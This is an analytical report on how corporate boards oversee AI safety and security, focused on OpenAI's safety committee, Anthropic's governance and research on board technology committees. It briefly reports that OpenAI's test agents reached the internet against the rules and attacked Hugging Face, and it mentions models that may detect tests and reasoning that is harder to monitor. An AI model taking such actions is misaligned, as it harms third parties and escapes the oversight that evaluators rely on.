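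The headline's word "ignored" is slightly misleading, because the executives answered. They had the information and decided that the schedule mattered more. The signs in May and June are reasons to improve the route from staff to executives, but in this case that route worked, and only someone above the executives could have overruled them.

In the emails, employees worried about monitoring during tests. They did not predict an attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI later concluded that monitoring would have caught it. A director who had seen the exchange in spring could have asked which tests were running without monitors, and why.

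The reporters saw the messages but did not publish them in full, and they did not identify the two employees or the executives who replied. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster". The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Employees told the reporters that Brockman and Stuckey made many of the daily security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved. If so, a briefing from Altman would give the SSC a second-hand account of security. The directors would learn more from Stuckey, but he would be reporting on the results of his own decisions.

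Outsiders also had trouble getting warnings through. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security risks, said his team's report of a serious flaw stalled in OpenAI's official programme and reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. As with the test in India, the information reached the right people because somebody knew whom to approach.

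Warnings from staff have also changed a major decision. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. The company was under intense public scrutiny and was reviewing many other incidents, so the decision may reflect that pressure more than how OpenAI normally responds to warnings. It is unclear whether the SSC took part in the decision.

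### What the SSC knew before 21 July

The public record does not show what the SSC knew before OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. There is no public evidence that anyone told the committee about the May sighting, the 27 June decision, the takeover that responders found on 5 July or the employees' emails, or that executives concealed them from it. The committee's work is confidential. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that Kolter cited this confidentiality in 2025 when he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever held up a release.

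Management could not have told the directors about the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July, because it did not know that the company's own agents were responsible. It could have told them about the earlier events, and the best opportunity was probably 5 July, when the company opened a formal security incident. Under a rule like Boeing's, which is meant to get significant incidents to directors within 24 hours, the SSC would have heard by 6 July, a day before the tests resumed.

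That probably would not have prevented anything. A notice written on 6 July would have described an outage and some repaired flaws, because that was how the incident's leaders understood it. The SSC would have needed someone able to read the responders' notes from 27 June and connect the two events. Kolter might have done so if he had seen the notes and had the time.

California's SB 53 requires quarterly briefings for directors on anonymous safety reports. If an eligible employee had reported the forbidden internet access through this channel in late May, the board could have heard about it by the end of June, but there is no public indication that anyone tried.

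The committee's role is visible only after the disclosure. OpenAI (2026) wrote on its disclosure page, first published on 21 July and since updated, that the SSC was overseeing a review of the breach. A spokesperson repeated this on 24 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). It is unclear what the oversight involved. The directors may have interviewed the on-call staff and read the employees' emails, or received progress reports from the executives whose decisions were under review. According to OpenAI's technical report, teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response, and outside experts assisted the company's lawyers.

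### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The company had been looking for the source of a leak after the news site The Information published an article on 1 September about Astra's design, which reportedly made the model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher.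 About a week later, the company called them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal identifies the outside researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research and wrote its summary of the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Its research leaders wrote in a public statement, carried by Financial Express in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the company had dismissed anyone for raising concerns and said they generally keep employment matters private.

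The researchers deny wrongdoing, and each gives a different account of the reason they heard:

- Korbak said that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni said that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any.
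- Wang said that the stated reason was access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting, had asked for its removal and had reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny being the source of the article about Astra. They add that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that people cannot monitor.

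An outsider cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has published no evidence, and the researchers cannot rebut an accusation that nobody has spelled out. Disappearing messages are consistent with hiding a leak, but also with an ordinary preference for privacy. The design of an unreleased model is a trade secret, and Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic also tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR. But according to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for outside investigators during the Hugging Face investigation, so a conscientious employee could easily have done something that managers prohibited only later.

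The dismissals matter to the SSC even if they were justified, because these researchers were close to information the committee needed. According to the letter, Balesni had discussed his work on monitoring with board members and senior executives. The letter also mentions rumours that a "board-level memo" had been shared, an allegation that the three say nobody put to them. It is unclear what the memo contained or who was supposed to have shared it.

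The three addressed their letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and made it public on 8 October. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion with safety researchers elsewhere, with clear rules for such contacts. They did not ask for their jobs back or for an inquiry into the dismissals.

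A research leader replied in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI then named four outside assessors in November, including METR, so the researchers' fear that it would use the dismissals to drop METR has not come true. Access still has limits, since METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings from an earlier pilot.

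All the known replies came from management. The SSC does not seem to have answered the letter publicly by early December, although it may have replied privately or examined the case. It was well placed to examine it, given the Foundation's right of access to the company's employees. Paul Christiano, who had joined the committee three weeks before the dismissals, founded the organisation from which METR grew. He would know what normal contact with METR looks like, though OpenAI's executives might consider him biased.

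A short statement that the directors had read the evidence and heard both sides would have let staff know that somebody other than their managers had checked, without revealing personnel details. The letter warns that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and Mowshowitz expects the same effect at other developers. Nobody has measured this effect, and the three have an obvious interest in the claim. But directors would struggle to notice such a change, because when staff stop reporting problems, the company can appear to have fewer of them.

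Kolter testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. If fear made them pass on 50% of warnings instead of 70%, the share that gets through the four-person chain in the earlier example would fall from 24% to 17%. A separate channel to the SSC might not make up the difference, because the same people would have to be willing to use it.

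## How do other frontier developers bring safety and security to their boards?

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, although much less is public about it than about the SSC. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the committee's two members when the company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The report does not describe the committee's remit or powers.

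Narasimhan and Liddell are both outside directors. Novartis has to prove to regulators that its drugs are safe, so Narasimhan has probably seen trial results that looked better in summary than in detail. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, according to Anthropic, and should know how auditors test management's figures. But neither has made a career in machine learning or computer security, and Narasimhan also has Novartis to run. Jay Kreps, a software engineer who co-founded the data company Confluent, sits on Anthropic's board but was not on the committee. The SSC, by comparison, has two machine learning researchers.

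Anthropic's committee therefore needs technical help more than the SSC does. Neither the Reuters report nor the governance provisions of Anthropic's safety framework mentions any staff working for the committee. On the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic has agreed to have outside evaluators embedded in the company, as OpenAI has done. It is unclear whether these evaluators would report to the directors or to management.

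The committee probably cannot stop a release either. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. If the committee had a veto like the SSC's, he would probably have noticed it.

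Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rule now applies to the company. Its first annual report, probably due in early 2027, should show who oversees the protection of model weights. However, the rule does not cover tests for dangerous capabilities.

The share sale also gave directors a personal reason to understand those tests, because most of a board must sign the filing for such a sale and directors can be liable for misleading statements in it. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes a draft that describes models' possible awareness of tests as "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If the final version kept that warning, Anthropic's directors can't later claim they weren't told about the limitation.

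### What Anthropic's directors and trustees approve

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decisions about Risk Reports. The table shows the role left to the directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of them, under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July.

| Matter | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|
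| An ordinary Risk Report and the decisions that follow | Told after the executives decide | Told after the executives decide |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Must approve | Must approve |
| Changes to the policy | Approves | Consulted |
| Choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Consulted | Must approve |
| An extra outside review | No stated right to one | Can require one |
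| Briefings on training, tests and safeguards | No stated schedule | Regular |
| Staff reports of possible breaches of the policy | Quarterly updates | No stated role |

Anthropic's trustees have a clearer right to an independent opinion than the directors they elect. Since April 2026, Anthropic has given trustees who doubt a Risk Report the right to require an outside review of all or part of it, by people who understand how capability tests can mislead and have no financial interest in the company. The board could presumably order a review under its general authority, but it would have to set the terms itself. In either case, the reviewers mainly judge the report's evidence and reasoning. The policy does not require anyone to give them the model and the computing power to repeat a test.

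Trustees need to know when to ask for a review. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and Kahn (2026) reported another appointment in October, that of Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Anthropic (2026) says trustees hold no equity in the company. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. His view seems fair for these three, though an astrophysicist should be able to tell strong evidence from weak. A person familiar with the matter told the reporter Cory Weinberg that trustees often attend board meetings and advise on safety and policy.

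The board and trust must approve a decision when the comparison with competitors plays "a major role" in it. The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgement calls on its interpretation, so an executive who has just approved a Risk Report may also decide whether the directors get a vote on it. The directors could object when they read the report, but the decision might already be in effect by then.

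Outside criticism arrives later still, because reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment. Directors may therefore have to form their view about a month before they can read the criticism. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report and may eventually require this. For now, a full outside review is required only if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Any one of the board, the trust, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide that the missing information is that important.

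Anthropic can also release a new model between Risk Reports. If the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its risks, but the rule about sending decisions and internal criticism to the board applies only to Risk Reports. Executives may well send directors these analyses too, though the policy does not require it. A director who wanted to see every major launch beforehand would have to ask the board to change the rules.

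Anthropic's directors and trustees have lost some of their earlier role. The company explained in 2024 that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The reason was sensible, but the change left executives to choose which tests to run. Under the May 2025 policy, according to Stelling and colleagues, the trustees received deployment decisions before Anthropic went ahead. Now executives only have to share their decisions "promptly" after approving a Risk Report.

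### Who would win a dispute at Anthropic?

Suppose the safety and risk committee wanted to delay a model by two months for more tests, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed. If the committee could not stop the release on its own, it would have to persuade the full board of seven, which includes Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three weeks later, both describe a trust that elects a majority of the board. Anthropic says the trust has had that majority in practice since Narasimhan joined. The seven co-founders control the other seats through a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the founders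 directs this share. If they cannot agree, it votes in proportion to everyone else's shares.

The trust's majority may be less secure than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten Associated Press story, reports that the trust elects three directors and shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control this committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. Listed companies normally need independent directors on the committee, but Nasdaq exempts those controlled by one shareholder or group. If the other six directors split evenly over the two-month delay, the deciding vote would go to the seventh, whom both the trust and the committee had accepted.

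The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit points out, because its power comes from choosing directors. But a majority of the board could overrule or replace him. Founders who lost that vote could then try to dissolve the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving it would require the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders' votes. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trust in a dispute over extra safety tests.

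Employees have a large financial interest in the outcome. NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 staff at about $232 billion. However, according to Mowshowitz, they vote on matters such as this through special shares, which carry votes almost in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Employees who had given up the most money would therefore have the most votes, which makes a vote to protect the share price less likely.

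Dissolving the trust also looks too slow and too public to settle an argument over two months of testing. The threat of dissolving it matters more, since trustees who know the founders could remove them may avoid a fight they would otherwise have started. The founders may not be the ones in a hurry, though, since Amodei postponed the company's next pre-training run in November. The harder case is if he is sincerely confident in a model and the committee isn't, because the other founders have worked closely with him for years and would probably trust his judgement.

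The founders gained their special share fairly late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the filing and finds no such share in the first, which gave the trust control. The share has no fixed end date, but International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes how it can expire. If the group that holds it includes fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the share. The trust would then become much more powerful, but possibly years after the most important decisions.

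Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can delay a profitable model for the public's benefit without breaching their duty to shareholders, though they are almost as free not to delay it. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Boston 25 News). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when that benefit is costly.

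### What twelve safety frameworks promise about boards

The most systematic comparison of developers' written commitments on board oversight is still the December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues. They gave each framework one of seven scores on each of 65 criteria, including 0% for no mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 90% for a comprehensive one. Firm promises scored higher than discretionary wording. One researcher made the first assessment of the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers averaged the results, giving more weight to criteria they considered important.

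They found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three of the twelve developers. OpenAI scored 90% because its SSC can demand reports and review decisions. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90%, because its framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. Anthropic scored 25%. Its board approved the policy and received reports on models and safeguards, but the policy did not assign oversight to a committee. The other nine developers, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, scored 10% or less.

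A high score for a committee did not guarantee a high score for risk reporting to senior management and the board, on which Naver scored only 10%. Its directors make the final decision but, as far as the framework shows, do not regularly receive the information they need to make it. Anthropic scored 75% for reporting despite its low score for the committee. OpenAI was the only one of the three to do well on both, although the SSC's experience in 2026 suggests that even a well-described reporting process can leave out a great deal.

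These scores rate documents rather than conduct, so a company could break detailed promises and still score well. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model's tests, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The researchers also did not judge whether a committee had competent members or used its powers. The percentages involve judgement too, so the difference between 10% and 25% on one criterion matters much less than that between 25% and 90%.

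Several of these arrangements have changed since the study. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now has a board committee for safety and security, which the study counted as missing. Its score might not rise much under the same method, because the study covered only safety frameworks, and the governance provisions in Anthropic's policy still don't give the committee a role. OpenAI's score is based on its April 2025 framework, which predates the SSC's explicit authority to halt releases. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, so a different board has final authority over xAI's models.

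### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's directors oversee a company that does little besides build AI models. Directors of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX also oversee businesses such as advertising, office software, social networks or rockets, so they have many more subjects to fit on the agenda alongside safety tests. The legal pressure on them may be weaker too, because a shareholder would find it harder to argue that one product among dozens is mission critical, as food safety was at Blue Bell.

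Directors at the three longer-established companies have a clearer role in security than in safety testing. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each said in their annual reports covering 2024 that the audit committee oversees cyber risk. These committees look at the security of the whole company, so a report on customer data and office networks could satisfy them without mentioning how well the model weights are protected, unless a director asked.

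Google DeepMind is a subsidiary, which puts Alphabet's directors at least one step further from its testers. Its framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether these bodies give advice or exercise oversight. In practice, internal councils of executives and specialists provide most of the advice and oversight. They may do this well, since their members understand the models, but those members also work for the company that wants to release the models. DeepMind scored 12% for governance overall, the lowest of these four developers, even though its framework covers a wider range of dangers than any other in the study.

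Microsoft has the most promising route to the board. Its 2024 report on responsible AI says that the board's environmental, social and public policy committee oversees the company's responsible AI policies and programmes. That remit covers much more than dangerous capabilities, and overseeing a policy is different from reading a test result. More important, the company's independent internal audit covers its safety framework, which earned Microsoft the study's highest score on that criterion, 50%. The auditors can examine records that testers would not think to send to directors.

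Stelling and colleagues could not establish whether Microsoft's auditors examine the risks of its models or only check that staff followed the procedures. An auditor who checks only procedures can confirm that a test took place, but not that the testers tried hard enough for its result to be meaningful. Under Microsoft's framework, senior executives have authority over decisions about individual models, and directors have no clear role in them.

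Meta's framework has fairly specific criteria for whether to release a model, and these scored 75% in the study, the same as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A leadership team inside the company applies them. But the framework scored zero for internal audit and little or nothing for oversight by a board committee, so directors have no stated way to check whether that team applied the criteria honestly. This makes the criteria less useful to a board that hears the results only from that team.

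Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, according to Weinberg, so outside directors who opposed him on a release would have little backing. The Straits Times reports that Meta for years resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. That dispute was about social media, but it suggests that a company where one person can outvote everyone else can ignore outsiders' warnings for a long time.

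Less is known about xAI than about the other developers. Its framework scored zero for reporting risks to senior management and the board, and 10% for how it decides whether to proceed with a model. The framework describes how staff should respond to an incident, with discretion at each step, and mentions that the company might survey employees about important future developments in AI. Executives could learn from a survey about risks they had missed, but directors would see the results only if somebody passed them on.

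SpaceX is now the parent company, so its board has final authority. Elon Musk runs SpaceX and holds shares with extra votes. The company moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's duty of oversight does not govern its directors. SB 53 requires quarterly briefings on staff reports, but it is unclear whether these go to SpaceX's directors or only to the subsidiary.

The table compares the developers. The entries for the last four come mainly from the 2025 frameworks, and a company may have committee charters or internal rules that go further. Any of these boards could order a delay under its general authority, so the fourth column shows who has a specific role in the decision.

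| Developer | Board committee for AI safety | What directors receive | Who decides on a release | Who controls shareholder votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Briefings, and any reports the committee requires | The chief executive, but the committee can halt it | The Foundation appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee, with no role stated in the policy's governance provisions | Risk Reports and internal criticism, normally after the decision | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and trust approval in one case | The founders, except for directors the trust elects |
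| Google DeepMind | Little or no mention in the framework | Cyber risk reports to Alphabet's audit committee; test results not stated | Internal councils | Alphabet's founders |
| Microsoft | A committee with a broader remit covers responsible AI | Cyber risk reports to the audit committee; test results not stated | Senior executives | No single shareholder |
| Meta | Little or no mention in the framework | Cyber risk reports to the audit committee; test results not stated | A leadership team | Mark Zuckerberg |
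| xAI | Little or no mention in the framework | Not stated | Not clearly stated | Elon Musk, through SpaceX |

Microsoft is the only one of the six where outside directors face neither a dominant founder nor a controlling parent. Its directors could probably insist on a delay more easily than Meta's, but its framework gives them no regular reason to consider one. Anthropic's directors receive more information and have the backing of a trust, but the information usually reaches them after executives have decided. Each board could fix its problem with little effort. Microsoft's could ask its internal auditors for an annual opinion on the tests themselves, and Anthropic's could require each Risk Report to reach the safety and risk committee a week before the chief executive signs it.

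## Do board committees and expert directors reduce security breaches?

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two of these developers known to have a board committee for AI safety, and two committees are too few to show whether the arrangement works. Ordinary companies offer much more evidence, at least about security, because researchers can compare thousands of boards and more than a thousand reported breaches. EY (2024) found that 95% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, disclosed in 2024 that at least one board committee oversaw cybersecurity, up from 76% in 2018. The audit committee had this role at 81% of the companies, and 29% named a committee with another focus, such as risk or technology.

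### Companies with committees report more breaches

Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, studied breaches reported between 2005 and 2014. They found that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in any given year than companies without one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if such committees prevented breaches.

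Young committees accounted for most of the extra breaches, and companies became less likely to suffer a breach as their committees became established. Share prices also fell less after an outside attack if the company had a committee. Investors apparently took the committee as a sign that the company could cope, but their confidence is weaker evidence than a record of the company actually coping.

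Price and Lankton (2017) examined technology committees at 23 Fortune 500 companies and found that all but one had a member with technical expertise. Most met more often than their charters required. This evidence doesn't fit the explanation that the committees existed only on paper.

Comparisons between companies with and without board technology committees can depend on very few breaches. In *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017) studied companies in the S&P 1500, a US share index, from 2005 to 2013. They counted each company once per year, giving 9,633 company-years. Companies reported breaches in 127 of these and had technology committees in 230. They had a committee in five of the 127 company-years with a breach (3.9%) and in 2.4% of the others.

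But 3.9% of 127 is five breaches. At the rate of companies without a committee, 230 company-years would have produced about three, and chance alone would produce five or more almost one time in five. After the researchers adjusted for size, profits and other differences, committees were still associated with more reported breaches, though five cases are a weak basis for any adjustment. The researchers took the result as a sign that committees help companies detect and report breaches.

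### How a useful committee can leave the count unchanged

A good committee should reduce the number of breaches but increase the share that the company finds and discloses, so the number of reported breaches could rise or fall.

Suppose 1,000 similar companies suffer a total of 50 breaches a year, and find and report 30% of them. That makes 15 reported breaches a year, close to the real rate in large American samples. The other numbers in the table are invented.

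| | Breaches | Share found and reported | Reported | Unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No committees | 50 | 30% | 15 | 35 |
| New committees, which have only improved detection | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Established committees, which have also halved breaches | 25 | 60% | 15 | 10 |

Between the first row and the last, committees halve the breaches and cut the unreported ones by more than two-thirds, but a researcher who compared only reported breaches would conclude that committees make no difference. In the middle row, committees look harmful. If committees improve detection quickly but take years to improve prevention, reported breaches would rise when a committee is new and fall as it ages. Higgs and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

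There is some direct evidence that board technology committees help companies detect breaches. In *Identifying Data Breaches Timely*, Xu, Liu and Li (2023) studied public companies that suffered breaches between 2010 and 2021 and found that those with technology committees identified them faster. The results are preliminary, and the researchers had not yet addressed the possibility that better-run companies both set up committees and find breaches quickly. The sample also excludes breaches that were never discovered.

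However, the same rise and fall could appear even if committees had no effect, provided companies set them up after a breach. Many companies with new committees would then have had a recent breach, and their reported breaches would return to normal whatever the committee did.

Companies strengthen board oversight of technology after security breaches and computer system failures. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* summarises a study in which breached companies were more likely to add oversight of technology to the audit committee's charter. The Whitman School of Management's *Novel Research Demonstrates Improvements in Board Level IT Governance* reports Michel Benaroch and Anna Chernobai's finding that companies improve their boards' technical competence after computer system failures.

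Company size also confuses the comparison. In Haislip and colleagues' sample, a typical company with a reported breach had about six and a half times the assets of a typical company without one. Large companies are also more likely to have technology committees. About 7% of the S&P 500 had one in 2012, compared with 2.4% of the S&P 1500, which adds a thousand smaller companies, over the whole period. Researchers can adjust for assets, but thieves care more about what a company stores than about how large its assets are.

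The most promising result for committees comes from *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, Wendy Frank's doctoral dissertation at Drexel University. It covers 70,606 company-years from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. When Frank compared companies with one another, most of the arrangements she studied, including committees and directors with relevant backgrounds, were associated with more breaches. She then compared each company with itself at other times, which removes lasting differences such as industry, and found that breaches were less likely when a company had a cybersecurity committee.

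Comparing a company's breach rate before and after it creates a committee can mislead if a breach prompted the committee. Imagine a company with a 1.5% chance of a breach each year. It has a breach in its fifth year and responds by creating a committee in the sixth. Its record before the committee is one breach in five years, or 20% a year. If the committee has no effect, the expected rate afterwards is still 1.5%, yet the committee would seem to have removed more than 90% of the risk. A convincing test would leave out the breach that prompted the committee and look only at what came later.

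Researchers who study boards through public filings face another difficulty, because companies' disclosures can change faster than their boards' practices. In February 2024, about 35% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad American share index, disclosed regular cybersecurity briefings for directors, according to *Managing Cyber Risk*. By June, after the SEC's disclosure rule had taken effect, the figure was above 98%. Some boards may have started holding briefings that spring, but most had probably been holding them already and disclosed them because the rule now required it.

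### Executives and directors who understand technology

A company can also promote or appoint people with technical knowledge to top positions. In *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, Kwon, Ulmer and Wang (2013) found that companies with a technology executive in the top management team were less likely to have breaches between 2003 and 2008.

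For a poster of an earlier version, *Information Risk Management and IT Executives' Structural Status*, Kwon, Rees and Wang searched news reports and found 232 incidents at public companies. Their estimate for technology executives was −0.366, with a standard error of 0.215. In a logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, that would mean about 31% lower odds of a breach. But the 95% range runs from roughly 55% lower to 6% higher, so the effect could be large or absent.

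Kwon and colleagues also report that breaches were less likely where technology executives had higher salaries. A company that pays its technology chief well and gives them a senior position probably takes security seriously in other ways too. And a technical executive adds knowledge to management, which already knows more than the board.

Studies of chief executives' technical expertise have produced opposite results. In a 2017 paper, Haislip and colleagues found that companies whose chief executives had technical expertise reported more breaches, which they attributed to better detection. Companies whose finance chiefs had such expertise reported fewer, which they attributed to better prevention. The same three researchers' later paper, *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, covered breaches from 2005 to 2017 and found that companies with technically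 expert chief executives reported fewer. Both interpretations are plausible, but if either an increase or a decrease in reported breaches can be taken as evidence that expertise improves security, counts of reported breaches cannot test whether it does.

The newest study in this group, *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026), examined whether Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018 had a chief executive who had worked in information technology and a board that shared directors with technology companies. Both were associated with a lower risk of a breach at the larger companies in the sample, compared with the smaller ones, and the two reinforced each other. This is encouraging for expertise at the top, though a director who also sits on a software company's board may know much more about selling software than about protecting it.

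The working paper *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* (2025) measures directors' knowledge more directly, using the share of a board's members who have a computing degree. It covers 22,106 company-years from 3,811 American companies between 2010 and 2021. The share had no clear link with the total number of cyberattacks or with attacks using malicious software. A higher share was associated with fewer cases of phishing (tricking people into revealing information), wrong security settings and unauthorised access. For each of these three, a one-percentage-point increase in the share was associated with 5.5% to 7.5% fewer cases.

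Those percentages apply to very small numbers. The companies suffered about three phishing attacks per 1,000 company-years, so a 6% reduction means one fewer attack in roughly 5,600 company-years. Directors with computing degrees were also rare, making up 0.1% of the average board. If boards had about ten members, only about 220 company-years included at least one such director. At the average rate, fewer than one phishing attack would be expected in those company-years even if these directors had no effect. If the trend held for larger increases, a board of ten with two such directors would have a negative number of expected phishing attacks, which is impossible.

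The paper's other findings may be more useful. When breaches did happen, companies with more technically educated boards lost fewer records and less money. Companies also added technically educated directors after attacks and later had fewer breaches. The researchers tried several ways to separate cause from effect, including measuring directors' education up to three years before the attacks. But there were so few of these directors that a handful of companies could account for much of the result.

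None of these studies shows what an expert director does that another director would not. For that, somebody had to talk to them.

### How directors question security chiefs

For *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) interviewed 20 directors (five with cybersecurity expertise), 11 executives in charge of security and seven consultants who advise boards. For three of the directors, they also interviewed a security chief (CISO) who reported to that director, which let them hear both sides of the relationship.

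The directors considered security one of their companies' main risks, and half of them worried about presiding over the next famous breach, such as the one at Equifax. Their boards received a report from the CISO at least once a year and often every quarter. Directors without expertise did most of what experts did: they asked questions, took training courses and heard from outside consultants.

Expert directors could do more with the answers than other directors could. CISOs said directors asked questions such as "How are we doing?" or, after a breach in the news, whether the same could happen to their company. An expert director noticed colleagues asking questions from lists published by professional groups without fully understanding them. A consultant observed that anyone can find a first question in a beginner's guide. Expertise shows in the next four questions, because each depends on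 what the CISO has just said.

People who had the expertise themselves viewed this problem very differently from those who did not. The table shows how many in each group answered yes. Not everyone gave a view on every question.

| Question | Directors without expertise | Expert directors | Executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does expertise substantially affect directors' questions? | 3 of 13 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |
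| Is it a concern that CISOs filter their reports? | Fewer than half | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |
| Does effective oversight require expertise on the board? | 5 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |

Experts naturally think that expertise matters, and some of the executives and consultants may hope for board seats themselves. But a CISO's job is easier when the board approves things readily, so CISOs who say that experts ask harder questions are partly arguing against their own convenience. Their testimony deserves more weight than that of the expert directors.

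Many boards depended on the CISO to teach them about security. CISOs explained basic concepts, described a good security programme, and suggested how mature the company's own programme should become. One steered the board towards a particular kind of audit because the directors did not know what they were asking for. Another gave directors a list of questions to ask the CISO. Lowry and colleagues call this circular governance, because the person being supervised sets the terms of the supervision. Boards deferred to these CISOs because directors lacked knowledge, whereas the usual story is of a chief executive who dominates the board. Most of the CISOs were fairly weak figures, two or more levels below the chief executive.

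Two directors volunteered for extra work, with very different results. One, a serving chief information officer (the executive who runs a company's computer systems), suggested an independent security review. When the board asked what the worry was, the director answered that nobody could know without looking. The company's chief information security officer admitted that the review would not have happened otherwise and that it forced the team to measure its own progress. The other director had no security background and met the technology and security chiefs every two months for detailed discussions. The technology chief described these meetings as three or four hours of training for the director. They may eventually help, but in the meantime they took up the executives' time without improving security.

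Filtering was the most sensitive subject, so the researchers asked people about other companies rather than their own. Most directors without expertise thought CISOs were unlikely or unable to hide problems, and one compared CISOs to internal auditors. But a CISO described pressure to filter from two successive bosses. The first, a technology chief, always wanted performance presented to the board in the best possible light. The second refused to show directors figures that made security spending look inefficient.

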